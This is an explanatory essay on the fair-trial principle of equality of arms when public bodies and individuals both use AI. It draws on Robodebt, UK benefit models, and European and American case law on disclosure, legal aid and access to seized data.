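# Equality of arms between the state and the individual when both use AI

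## The individual, the state and the AI on each side

Equality of arms is the fair-trial rule that each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. Judges developed the rule for contests between human lawyers. Public bodies now use AI to choose whom to check, to read files and to draft decisions, while the people affected paste official letters into chatbots and ask what to do next. The rule's requirements when both sides use AI are far from settled.

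A state AI is a system that a public body uses to investigate, prosecute, make decisions or defend them. An advocate AI advises or argues for one person in a dispute with a public body. It may be a purpose-built legal tool or a free chatbot on the person's phone.

### Three kinds of encounter

In criminal cases, the state accuses the individual. Police investigate, a prosecutor brings a charge, and a court may take away the defendant's liberty. *AI in our Justice System* (Adams Bhatti, 2025), a report for the British law reform charity JUSTICE, defines criminal justice as the whole process from investigation to punishment and rehabilitation.

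More often, a government office makes a decision, such as stopping a benefit, assessing a tax bill or refusing a visa, and the person who disagrees has to start the challenge. Adams Bhatti calls this field administrative justice, meaning how the state treats the people who interact with it, and it affects almost everyone.

A person may also request records under a freedom of information law, or take a grievance to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies. A single request seldom matters as much as a trial, but the records she obtains may become her evidence in an appeal.

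A tribunal is a body like a court, but usually more specialised and less formal, that hears disputes about matters such as benefits, tax or immigration. An appeal is a request that a tribunal or a higher court review a decision and correct it. The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. Disclosure is the duty of one side, especially the prosecution, to show the other side relevant material it holds. Legal aid is public money that pays for advice or a lawyer when a person cannot afford one. A self-represented litigant, called a "pro se" litigant in the United States, is someone who conducts their case without a lawyer.

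How much a party loses by having a poor advocate also depends on the procedure. Under an adversarial procedure, the usual model in England and the United States, each side finds its own evidence and makes its own arguments, and the judge chooses between them. Under a judge-led (inquisitorial) procedure, more common in continental Europe, the judge decides what to investigate, calls for documents and questions the witnesses. A poor advocate does much more harm under the adversarial model, because nobody else is responsible for finding what the advocate missed. British benefit tribunals fall between the two models, where the department and the claimant each put a case but the panel is supposed to ask its own questions.

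### What public bodies use

*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, maps 45 AI tools in or next to the British justice system, leaving out most of criminal justice. Government bodies account for 22 of the tools and access-to-justice organisations for 5. Professionals and officials use 29, and the public uses 16. In the United States, federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, 445 of them "high-impact", according to the official inventory cited in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). These counts show how many different uses the state has found for AI, but they are a poor measure of power, since one model that screens a national caseload gives the state more power than a dozen pilots.

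One job for the state's AI is selecting whom to investigate. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reports that the department is testing a model that identifies claims for review, with staff making all decisions. A month earlier, the department had told Parliament in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and a fraud investigation looks for an offence. But the distinction is little help to a claimant who has to find old papers and explain herself because a model ranked her claim as risky.

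An earlier DWP model shows some of the effects of selection in practice. Since May 2022 it has flagged suspicious requests for advances, the loans that new claimants can take while they wait for a first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, according to its fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department's own analysis, which the National Audit Office describes in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, found that the model sent too many claimants aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, for review. Those groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence, whatever staff decided.

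A second use of AI is sifting evidence. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge hearing a dispute with HMRC, the tax authority, became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision using Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' documents. Sargeant notes that only humans evaluated the material. A tribunal is neutral, but a summary that omits the weaker party's best point could harm her case as much as a strong argument from the tax authority. In criminal justice, JUSTICE is exploring how AI could help prosecutors with disclosure, which means deciding what to share with the defence. This is still research, but in a live system a state AI would help determine what the defendant gets to read.

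The state also uses AI when deciding claims. The Home Office uses AI tools for asylum casework across a national caseload, and Lord Justice Birss, the senior English judge who leads on AI, has described judges using it to look for internal inconsistencies in their draft judgments. Officials and judges present these systems as help for a human who remains responsible. That may be right, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a British deployment that tested whether the human check works, and no British study of what happened to a person whose case went through an AI-assisted process.

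Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the legal scholar Aziz Huq to sort state AI into targeting, adjudication and forensic techniques, such as machine learning that analyses breath alcohol. The distinction is useful because each kind gives the individual something different to challenge. Targeting is hard to detect, since the individual learns only that somebody wants to see her papers. A forensic result is presented as evidence, which her lawyer can challenge if an expert can examine the method. Adjudication, where an algorithm sets the outcome, is the most open to challenge. Katyal recounts an older West Virginia case in which a contractor's secret formula cut a disabled woman's care funding from $130,000 to $72,000. A court sided with her because nobody had told her which factors the formula used.

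### What individuals have

Most people have a general chatbot, built on the same kind of large language model that powers many government tools. In the winter of 2025–26, researchers at JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the first large study of public use of chatbots for legal help. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233, or about one in six, had asked a chatbot for help with it, JUSTICE reports in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Those who used chatbots asked about their rights, had letters drafted and looked for reassurance. One person, chased by a bailiff over council tax on a home they had already left, wanted "a script for me to say on the phone".

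Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) and somewhat more likely to have gone to a legal helpline or to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. They were also younger and more often male and employed. So people who can already get some help seem to be adding AI to it, rather than AI reaching those who have none. The survey is good evidence that people take legal problems to chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence about disputes with the state, because most of the conversations that people shared concerned shops, landlords and employers.

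Some tools work through an adviser instead. Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, bases its answers on a fixed set of source documents. It runs in six offices, and a national rollout is planned. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic released more than 20 legal add-ons for its model Claude, including tools for legal aid clinics and for people without lawyers. Defence lawyers can subscribe to research products such as Lexis+AI or CoCounsel, which combine a general model with a curated legal database.

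Without AI, people with a legal problem often have nobody to help them. Around 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support, according to the Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulation of lawyers there. The board also warns, in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, that people who use an AI legal tool directly may lack the professional oversight and complaints process that a solicitor's client has.

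### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government automated accusations of debt and left people to disprove them. The scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, used tax records to claw back welfare payments. It relied only on data-matching and division, not on AI in today's sense.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes described the scheme's method in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). A computer compared the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to the benefits agency. If the two differed and the person did not explain the gap, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the period and treated the result as the person's earnings. Suppose a worker earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and was unemployed and on benefit for the second half. If her employer had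 reported the $26,000 against the whole year, the system would assign her $1,000 for each fortnight in which she had earned nothing, and very likely a debt would follow. The statute tied benefit to what a person actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with it.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when needed. The automated scheme reached 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices didn't explain how the sum was reached. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic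 injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the agency had the legal power throughout to demand the missing payslips itself. The scheme had in effect moved the burden of proof from the government to the individual.

Some people appealed and won, with tribunal members setting debts aside because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The agency obeyed each order but kept averaging in other cases, which was easier because nobody published those first-level rulings. In 2019 two recipients went to the Federal Court. The agency recalculated the first one's debt to nil, hoping to end her case before a ruling. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475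 million for about 125,000 claimants, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

A good advocate AI might not have changed much. The legal flaw was simple, and a current chatbot could probably spot it from a fair description of the method. But recipients had no such description, many had no payslips, and a win for one person did not stop the method from being used against everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several remedies that address these gaps: a clear path to review, a plain-language account of how the automation works, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms.

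### A notice for £4,000

Suppose a claimant in Britain receives an automated notice that she owes £4,000 in overpaid benefit and that deductions will begin unless she responds. She has no lawyer. She photographs the notice and asks an AI to help her appeal.

She may owe all of the money, some of it or none. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, so real overpayments are common. Yet staff in the department's main review programme found only 20% of the Universal Credit claims they reviewed that year to be incorrect. The government may also have made the mistake itself. Official error caused £1.0 billion of the overpayments, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a report by MPs. So at the start, even with her AI's help, she doesn't know the merits of her case, meaning how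 strong it is on the facts and the law, regardless of how well anyone argues it.

The department has her payment history, the wage data, the software that produced the figure and staff who handle such disputes all year, while she has a letter and an AI that may write as well as any the department uses. Her AI can explain the notice, ask for the calculation, look up the rules on recovery and draft the appeal. It cannot read records it has not been given, and it may have to tell her that the department is right.

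Her position raises four questions. Is "equal AI" a coherent aim, and would it mean equality in the model, the data, the money spent on running it or the chance of winning? Whom should her AI serve when her interest in paying nothing conflicts with the tribunal's interest in the truth, or with the interests of the company that built it? Can anyone bring about equality, given who would have to supply her AI and pay for it? Would an AI as capable as the department's be enough, when the department would still hold the records and could still deduct the money from her next payment?

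## What courts mean by equality of arms

The European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom. Article 6 entitles everyone to a fair hearing when a court decides a criminal charge against them or a dispute about their "civil rights and obligations". The article does not mention equality of arms, but judges at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg read the principle into the word "fair". The wording they still use comes from a case that arose from a dispute between a Dutch company and its bank.

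### The test

Equality of arms means that each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that do not put it at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a company, claimed that its bank had orally agreed to extend its credit. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had attended the meeting. Dutch law did not then allow a party to testify in its own case, and the Dutch judges treated the director as a party. Dombo dismissed him before the hearing, but the judges called the dismissal a sham. So the branch manager testified about the meeting and the director could not. The European Court held by five votes to four that this was unfair.

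The test protects the chance to present a case but does not guarantee the result. The Court refused to compensate Dombo for the lawsuit it had lost, because nobody could know whether the Dutch judges would have believed the director. The test is also comparative. The director's exclusion was unfair because the other person at the meeting had testified.

In its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes, Dombo argued that parties should be able to fight each other "with equal means" and that neither should suffer a substantial disadvantage. The European Court included only the second idea in its test. Judge Martens, dissenting, thought even that went too far, since someone might read it as a duty to give both sides "substantively equal chances of success". He thought equality of arms could only be formal, meaning an equal opportunity to present arguments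 and evidence to the court. Bernhardt and Pekkanen (1993), in their joint dissent in *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands*, wrote of equal "chances and possibilities" and likewise found no violation.

The principle of equality of arms entered the case law of the European Court of Human Rights in *Neumeister v. Austria* (1968). Austria had held Fritz Neumeister, a businessman suspected of fraud, from July 1962 to September 1964 without trying him. He complained that the judges who considered his requests for release heard the prosecutor but not him or his lawyer. The Court recorded this complaint with the German term *Waffengleichheit*, literally "equality of weapons". The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, saw no violation on this point. The Court reached the same result because it thought the principle did not extend to requests for release,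 but it said the Commission had rightly treated equality of arms as part of a fair trial.

Dombo's opponent was a bank, and the 1993 judgment limited its wording to disputes between "opposing private interests". That limit no longer applies. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), which covers civil cases, states the test without it and lists several violations in which the stronger party was a public body. In *Hentrich v. France* (1994), a tax authority gave reasons so brief and general that the woman appealing could not argue against them. In *Yvon v. France* (2003), a dispute over compensation for expropriated land, the state's representative had far better access to the relevant information and considerable influence over the court's assessment. *Yvon* is probably the closest precedent for a dispute in which the state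 uses AI, because much of the state's advantage was its access to information.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025) words the test slightly more strictly for criminal trials, saying that conditions must not place a party at "a disadvantage" and omitting the word "substantial". Among the Guide's examples, a French court violated the principle when it made a defence lawyer wait fifteen hours and then plead in the early morning. A Turkish defendant's complaint that the prosecutor stood on a raised platform failed because the platform did not hamper his defence. A trial is not unfair merely because an expert works for the prosecution. Fairness depends on the expert's role and conduct and on how the judges treat the opinion. A court would presumably reason in the same way about the output of a prosecutor's AI. The Court has also begun to apply the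 principle to large digital files, as in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019).

### When one side has no lawyer

A faulty rule excluded the director, and a judge could have fixed that by letting him speak, but poverty is harder to remedy. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), a woman who wanted a judicial separation from her husband could not find a solicitor she could afford. Ireland told the European Court of Human Rights that she was free to appear in the High Court alone. The Court answered that the Convention guarantees rights that are "practical and effective", and that she had to be able to present her case "properly and satisfactorily". It doubted that she could do so without a lawyer, because separation cases involved difficult law, expert evidence and a good deal of emotion. The petitioner had a lawyer in all 255 separation cases started in Ireland between 1972 and 1978.

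The judges thought Mrs Airey would be at a disadvantage if her husband had a lawyer, but they reached their conclusion "quite apart from this eventuality". She needed help even if he had none. *Airey* therefore applies an adequacy standard, which requires enough help to present one's case properly, whatever the other side has. *Dombo* compares the parties with each other. The two standards often lead to the same result, which may be why the Court has not taken much trouble to separate them. They give different results when the individual has decent help and the state has something much better, which could become common if both use AI.

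Both standards appear in *Case of Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), a European Court of Human Rights case about the longest trial in English history. McDonald's had sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel over a campaign leaflet. Steel earned about £65 a week when she had bar work, and Morris was an unemployed single parent. They applied for legal aid, but English law did not provide it for defamation. The trial lasted 313 court days and involved about 40,000 pages of documents and 130 witnesses.

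McDonald's had a team of specialist lawyers throughout and spent more than £10 million, by the judgment's estimate. Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations. Volunteer lawyers drafted their first pleadings and represented them at five pre-trial hearings and on three occasions during the trial. They otherwise represented themselves. They could not afford the daily transcripts, which cost £750, and for much of the trial they bought copies that arrived 25 days late. The English judges gave them a lot of latitude. The trial judge rephrased their questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal did its own legal research to fill gaps in their argument.

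The British government argued that taxpayers should not have to put two campaigners on an equal footing with McDonald's. The Court agreed that a state need not use public money to secure "total equality of arms", as long as it meets the *Dombo* test, but still found a violation. Sporadic help from volunteers and generous judges could not replace "competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer", and in such a demanding case the gap in legal help between the two sides was bound to cause unfairness.

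Whether a person needs a lawyer depends on what is at stake, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well she can represent herself. Three years before its ruling in the McDonald's case, the same Court found no violation in *McVicar v. the United Kingdom* (2002), where a libel defendant had no legal aid. McVicar was an experienced journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks, and a specialist solicitor had acted for him before it. Most disputes with a benefits office look more like his case than like the McDonald's trial, at least in length.

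### Outside Europe

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on those rights, provides that all persons are equal before the courts. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explains in General Comment No. 32 (2007) that this includes equality of arms. All parties must have the same procedural rights, unless the law makes a distinction on objective and reasonable grounds that causes the defendant no actual disadvantage or other unfairness. The Committee's example of a breach is a rule that lets only the prosecutor appeal. The Committee also encourages states to provide free legal aid outside criminal cases and says they may sometimes have a duty to do so, but its definition of equality of arms covers procedural rights rather than resources.

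The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda tried people for genocide and war crimes, with small defence teams facing a large international prosecution office. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, Duško Tadić argued on appeal that he had not had equality of arms because the Bosnian Serb authorities had obstructed his search for witnesses. The Appeals Chamber ruled in 1999 that judges must give a party every practicable help within their power, but that the principle did not cover obstacles beyond the court's control. When Clément Kayishema and Obed Ruzindana complained about the prosecution's greater resources, the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges ruled in 2001 that equality of arms does not necessarily mean equal money or staff.

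In a 2005 decision in the case of Naser Orić, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges later gave a reason for this that goes beyond cost. A prosecutor has to prove every element of the crime, while the defence may need only to cast doubt on a few specific points. The judges therefore looked for the two sides' time and witnesses to be roughly proportionate rather than equal. Even by that standard, they found that the trial judges had cut Orić's defence too far. By the same reasoning, a defendant would not need as much computing power as the state used for its whole investigation, but she would need enough to test that investigation.

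### The American cases

American courts have no general doctrine of equality of arms. They rely mainly on the Due Process Clauses of the Constitution, which forbid the government from taking life, liberty or property without fair procedure. They usually ask whether a person had enough means to present their case.

*Wardius v. Oregon* (1973) comes closest to the European idea. Oregon required a defendant to reveal his alibi witnesses before trial but gave him no right to learn how the prosecution would rebut them. The Supreme Court struck this down because disclosure had to run both ways. It added in a footnote that the state's inherent advantages in gathering information suggest that any imbalance should favour the defendant. However, the decision concerned a disclosure rule and cost the state very little.

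The Court has been stricter when the remedy costs money. *Ross v. Moffitt* (1974) concerned a poor defendant who had already lost one appeal with a free lawyer and wanted another lawyer to ask a higher court to take the case. The Court said the state owed him an adequate opportunity to present his claims, but had no duty "to duplicate the legal arsenal" that a richer defendant could buy. The Court was comparing a poor defendant with a rich one, while a European court would compare him with the prosecutor. A defendant could be as well off as other defendants and still be badly outmatched by the state.

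*Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) specified part of what an adequate defence requires. Glen Ake, on trial for murder, pleaded insanity, but no psychiatrist had assessed his sanity at the time of the killings, and he could not pay for one. The Court held that when a defendant shows that his sanity will be a significant issue at trial, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist. It reasoned that he was entitled to the basic tools of an adequate defence, but not to a psychiatrist of his choice or to everything a wealthy defendant could buy. If prosecutors come to rely on AI analysis that no lawyer can check unaided, a defendant could argue from *Ake* that a comparable AI system, or an expert who understands the prosecution's system, has become a basic tool. A court might not accept this argument, which extends the case well beyond psychiatry.

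The minimum protection is lower in civil cases. Michael Turner was sentenced to up to a year in jail for not paying child support. Neither he nor the child's mother had a lawyer. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the state did not automatically have to provide him with one, as long as it used other safeguards: notice that his ability to pay was the critical issue, a form to collect his financial details, a chance to answer questions about them, and an express finding by the judge that he could pay. South Carolina had provided none of these, so Turner won. The Court worried that giving only him a lawyer would create an imbalance against the mother. It left open cases in which the parent owes the money to the government, which is likely to have a lawyer or other competent representative. A person facing a benefits agency is in a similar position.

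In *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981), however, a state ended a mother's parental rights at a hearing where it had a lawyer and she did not, and the Court found no violation on the facts, by five votes to four. It required judges to decide case by case whether a parent needed a lawyer, starting from a presumption against appointing one where nobody risks jail.

### Before a case reaches court

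Much of what a state AI does happens in an office, before any judge is involved. European and American law differ considerably here.

Article 6 covers disputes over social security benefits, including benefits that do not depend on contributions, and some requests for official documents. According to the European Court of Human Rights' civil guide, it does not cover ordinary tax assessments, asylum, deportation or visas, because the Court does not treat these as disputes about "civil" rights. A severe enough tax penalty can count as a criminal charge, and national law may give more protection than the Court requires. General Comment No. 32 makes a similar distinction and lists social security benefits among the matters covered.

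Even in benefits cases, the office that makes the decision need not meet the standards of Article 6 if the person can then go to a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning one that can re-examine the central facts and overturn the decision. That court must look more closely at a simple question of fact than at a specialist judgement about town planning. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), a board that included local councillors disbelieved a woman's explanation for claiming housing benefit late, and no independent court could decide the point again. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6. Disputes over court review still arise, and the Court's *Article 6 Civil* page lists an October 2026 judgment about a bidder who could not get a court to review a mayor's decision on leasing municipal property.

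A department can choose a claim with one model, calculate a debt with another and send out the demand without anyone having to ask whether the arms are equal. That question arises when someone appeals. A scheme like Robodebt could therefore comply with Article 6 in every case that reached a proper tribunal and still collect unlawful debts from everyone who paid without appealing.

In the United States, due process applies to the agency itself. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out the test for what it requires. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of a questionnaire and medical reports, and he wanted a hearing before the payments ended. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of extra or substitute safeguards; and the government's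 interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge because medical reports seemed fairly reliable evidence, eligibility did not depend on poverty, and he could have a full hearing afterwards.

Lawyers and economists often turn this into a formula. Let V be what the person stands to lose, Δp the reduction in the chance of error that a safeguard would bring, and C its cost to the government. The safeguard is worthwhile if

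Δp × V > C.

Suppose that help with a £4,000 overpayment notice would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 20% to 10%. The expected benefit is 0.10 × £4,000, or £400, so the test would easily justify a £5 AI that explains the calculation but not a £1,000 lawyer. Judges do not really calculate like this, and the Court in *Mathews* said that cost alone was not decisive. A wrong demand for £4,000 can also do much more than £4,000 of harm to someone living on benefits. Still, the formula shows how cheap AI might change the law without any change in doctrine, by making help that was once too expensive look like a reasonable safeguard.

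The American method leaves out the imbalance between the parties. The agency's AI matters only for its effect on the risk of error. The claimant's case for help gets weaker if the system makes the agency more accurate, however far behind the agency she is, and stronger if it makes bad decisions look convincing.

In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court held that, under the statute, people who ask the Social Security Administration to waive an overpayment must have the chance of an oral hearing before the agency starts recovering the money. Whether a person was at fault, and whether recovery would be unfair to her, can depend on whether an official believes her. People who only disputed the arithmetic did not get this right, because an official can check that on paper.

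### The £4,000 notice under three readings

Suppose the British claimant with the £4,000 notice has reached the tribunal with no AI and no adviser. The department has used a strong AI to search her payment history for apparent inconsistencies and write its submission.

If equality of arms means equal procedural rights, as it does for Judge Martens and in General Comment No. 32, she has probably received it. She and the department can each file documents, read what the other files and answer it at the hearing. This reading has considerable support in the cases, and a tribunal would breach it by withholding the department's submission from her or by letting only one side use AI. But it ignores whether she can use those rights, and a right to comment on 300 pages is of little use to someone who cannot follow them.

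The reading that best fits the Strasbourg judgments is that she must not be at a substantial disadvantage, and whether she is depends on the details of the dispute. If the question is whether she earned £900 or £1,200 in one month, the tribunal can ask the department for the figures and ask her for a payslip. She may manage well, as McVicar did, and the department's AI gives it very little advantage. If the sum rests on three years of fluctuating wages, a disputed account of who lived in her home, and a machine-made analysis that neither she nor the panel can check, her position becomes more like that of Steel and Morris. The state would then have to address the disadvantage, though not necessarily by providing an AI. Under *Airey*, the state can choose how to do this. It could pay for an adviser, simplify the procedure, or have an official explain the calculation line by line.

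The third reading, equal means, would entitle her to a system as good as the department's. No leading judgment supports this reading. Dombo argued for equal means and did not get them, Steel and Morris won without them, the Rwanda tribunal refused to require them, and *Ross* rejects a related demand. A claimant who argued today only that the department's AI was better than hers would almost certainly lose, because she would also have to show what the gap stopped her from doing.

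### Is the rule too weak?

Help can come too late. Steel and Morris asked for legal aid in 1992, their trial ended in 1996, and the Strasbourg judgment came in 2005. They had complained to the Commission before the trial began, but it turned them away, noting that they seemed to be making "a tenacious defence" without legal aid. People who cope bravely can thus weaken their claim to help. Something similar could happen to a claimant who uses a chatbot to write fluent letters. She will look able to represent herself, which counts against needing a lawyer, even if she cannot answer questions about those letters at the hearing.

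Governments also tend to read the judgments narrowly. After *Airey*, Ireland introduced civil legal aid in 1980, according to the Council of Europe's *Airey v. Ireland*. But *The legacy of Airey v Ireland*, which draws on interviews with Irish Legal Aid Board staff, argues that marital breakdown cases have dominated the scheme ever since and that needs in many other areas of law remain unmet. After *Steel and Morris*, the British minister Lord Falconer told the House of Lords that the government did not intend to extend legal aid to defamation cases generally, according to Statewatch's *UK: McLibel 2 denied a fair trial*.

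The usual reply is that judges cannot equalise budgets. They do not raise taxes, and they see one case at a time, so they cannot weigh the need for a lawyer against the hospital or school that would lose money to pay for one. *Our Legal Heritage*, in Irish Legal News, recalls that Síofra O'Leary, a former president of the Strasbourg Court, said in 2021 that the Court "treads carefully when it comes to the social and economic consequences" of its decisions. A legal duty to match spending would also be odd in practice, because the taxpayer would have had to pay for another barrister each time McDonald's hired one.

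This seems right as an argument against requiring equal means. It is a much weaker justification for a disadvantage that a court could easily remove, like the missing testimony in *Dombo* or the uninformative reasons in *Hentrich*. A tribunal can order the department to show how it arrived at £4,000 without equalising the parties' budgets.

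## Access to the state's data, search tools and algorithms

A tribunal can easily order a department to explain one figure. Knowing what to ask for is harder when the state has seized millions of files and put only a few thousand pages before the court.

### The Icelandic bank case

In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by four convicted men about access to seized data. The case arose from the collapse of Kaupþing, one of Iceland's largest banks, in October 2008. A few weeks before the collapse, the bank had announced that a member of Qatar's royal family had bought 5% of its shares. Investigators found that the bank had lent the whole purchase price. A special prosecutor charged the four men, including the bank's chairman and chief executive, and the Icelandic courts sent them to prison for between four and five and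 a half years.

The prosecutor searched the data with Clearwell, a program that returns every document containing chosen keywords. Investigators then searched and read the results to decide what was relevant. The government described three layers of data: everything seized, the "investigation documents" and the evidence filed in court. The defendants added a fourth layer, the documents that Clearwell had tagged, and much of the case was about those documents.

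| Layer | Size | What the defence could see |
|---|---|---|
| Everything seized | About 20 million e-mails, plus other files | Their own e-mails and surviving recordings of their own tapped calls |
| Documents tagged by Clearwell | About 776,000 | No general access and no list |
| Investigation documents | Not stated in the judgment | All of them, with a list |
| Evidence filed in court | Some 6,300 pages | All of it |

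The defence wanted to run its own searches and asked for a list of the tagged documents, or at least of those matching 15 search terms. The Icelandic courts refused because no such list existed and the police had no duty to create one. The defendants told the European Court of Human Rights that this gave the prosecution a monopoly on digital search. In another case from the financial crisis, they said, prosecutors had claimed that a bank made a loan without security, and the mistake came to light only when the defence could search certain e-mails.

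The government replied that equality of arms does not give a defendant the powers of the police. It argued that if investigators had searched the computers at the bank's offices, nobody would have expected the defence to search there too. The e-mails also contained private information about customers and staff, and a list of the e-mails would have run to about 400,000 pages. The defence could have proposed keywords to the prosecutor but had not.

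The Court accepted that a prosecutor may sift a vast amount of unprocessed material. It added that letting the defence help define what counts as relevant would be an important safeguard. But the four men had not named any issue that a new search might clear up, and the judges were reluctant to approve a "fishing expedition". The judges also considered that the prosecution had no advantage over the defence regarding the full collection, because it did not know what was in it either.

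The judges were more critical about the tagged documents, because investigators had chosen among these without involving the defence or a judge. They said that another search would have been fairly simple, that privacy was not an insurmountable obstacle, and that refusing to allow one would in principle raise an issue under Article 6. The defendants still lost on this point, by six votes to one, mainly because they had never formally asked a court for access to the full collection or for further searches. They won on a separate complaint about a judge whose son had worked for the bank.

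Judge Pavli dissented. He compared the demand for specifics to asking the defence for the precise location of a needle in a haystack, and pointed out that the defence had in fact asked for lists based on keywords. He thought the defence's searches would have been no more of a fishing expedition than the prosecution's. In large cases, he wanted prosecutors to give the defence searchable files by default, with search capacities comparable to their own.

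Pavli seems right about the advantage, since nobody had read all 20 million e-mails but only the prosecution could search them. The majority is stronger on procedure, because Icelandic law let the defence lawyers propose a search and take a refusal to a judge. Language models weaken the practical objections, because software can read a list of 400,000 pages, but they strengthen the privacy objection, because the same software could extract every customer's debts from the e-mails.

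### The same model with different files

Suppose both sides in such a case use the same model. The state AI can search all 20 million messages, while the advocate AI has only the 6,300 filed pages. Even if each page were a separate e-mail, that would be about one message in 3,200.

Somewhere in the seizure is a note from a bank clerk confirming that security for a disputed loan has arrived. Let r be the chance that the model recognises the note as important when it has access to it, and s the chance that the note got through the prosecutor's filters and into the filed evidence. If somebody asks the state AI to look, it finds the note with probability r. The advocate AI finds it with probability

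s × r.

If r is 95% and s is 10%, the state's chance is 95% and the defendant's is 9.5%. A perfect model would raise the defendant's chance only to 10%. Giving both sides equally capable models makes r the same for both, but only disclosure can raise s.

The advocate AI would miss more than the note. It cannot read the messages sent just before and after an incriminating e-mail if nobody filed them. It cannot count how often the bank made similar loans without approval, which would matter to a defendant who says this was normal practice. When the file has no record of any security, it cannot determine whether there was none or whether the prosecutor left the note out.

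A capable model can still help its user get more data. It may detect that the message a reply answers is missing, or that an attachment was never filed, and draft a request for that document. The European Court of Human Rights wanted this kind of detail from the Icelandic defendants. But this works only when the files show that something is missing, and the clerk's note may have left no trace in the 6,300 pages.

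### Time, software and raw data

In *Rook v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2019), the defence eventually got most of what the Icelanders had wanted. Police investigating bribery at an electronics retailer had recorded about 45,000 calls and seized some 14 million files, and they put 28 transcripts and about 1,100 of the files into the case file. Michael Rook's lawyer could listen to the calls at the police premises, and later in prison with his client, during office hours and with an officer present. At first he had to give the police his search terms so that they could retrieve the recordings, and such terms may reveal a good deal about the defence to the other side.

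The lawyer also received a copy of the 14 million files, but he needed a program costing €4,031.72 to open them. The trial court refused to pay because it assumed that Rook, who had three lawyers, could afford the software. A readable copy arrived on 4 September 2012, three months into the trial, and judgment followed on 21 December. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no violation. They reasoned that Rook's lawyer needed only an effective opportunity to identify what mattered, not to read everything, and that Rook knew his own dealings best.

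The lawyer would have had to read about 130,000 files a day to finish them all in that time. AI now makes this feasible, so a complaint like Rook's about time would probably be weaker today. File formats and the right to a copy now matter more. A defendant's AI cannot analyse recordings that his lawyer may hear only on a police laptop, and the Court accepted the German authorities' privacy reasons for refusing to provide copies.

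A court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher in Turkey, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock, a messaging app. He received reports based on the ByLock data but not the underlying data. The European Court of Human Rights' *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) announced that the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, had found his trial unfair by 16 votes to 1. Even with the reports, he still had an interest in the raw data because he could not verify the evidence without it.

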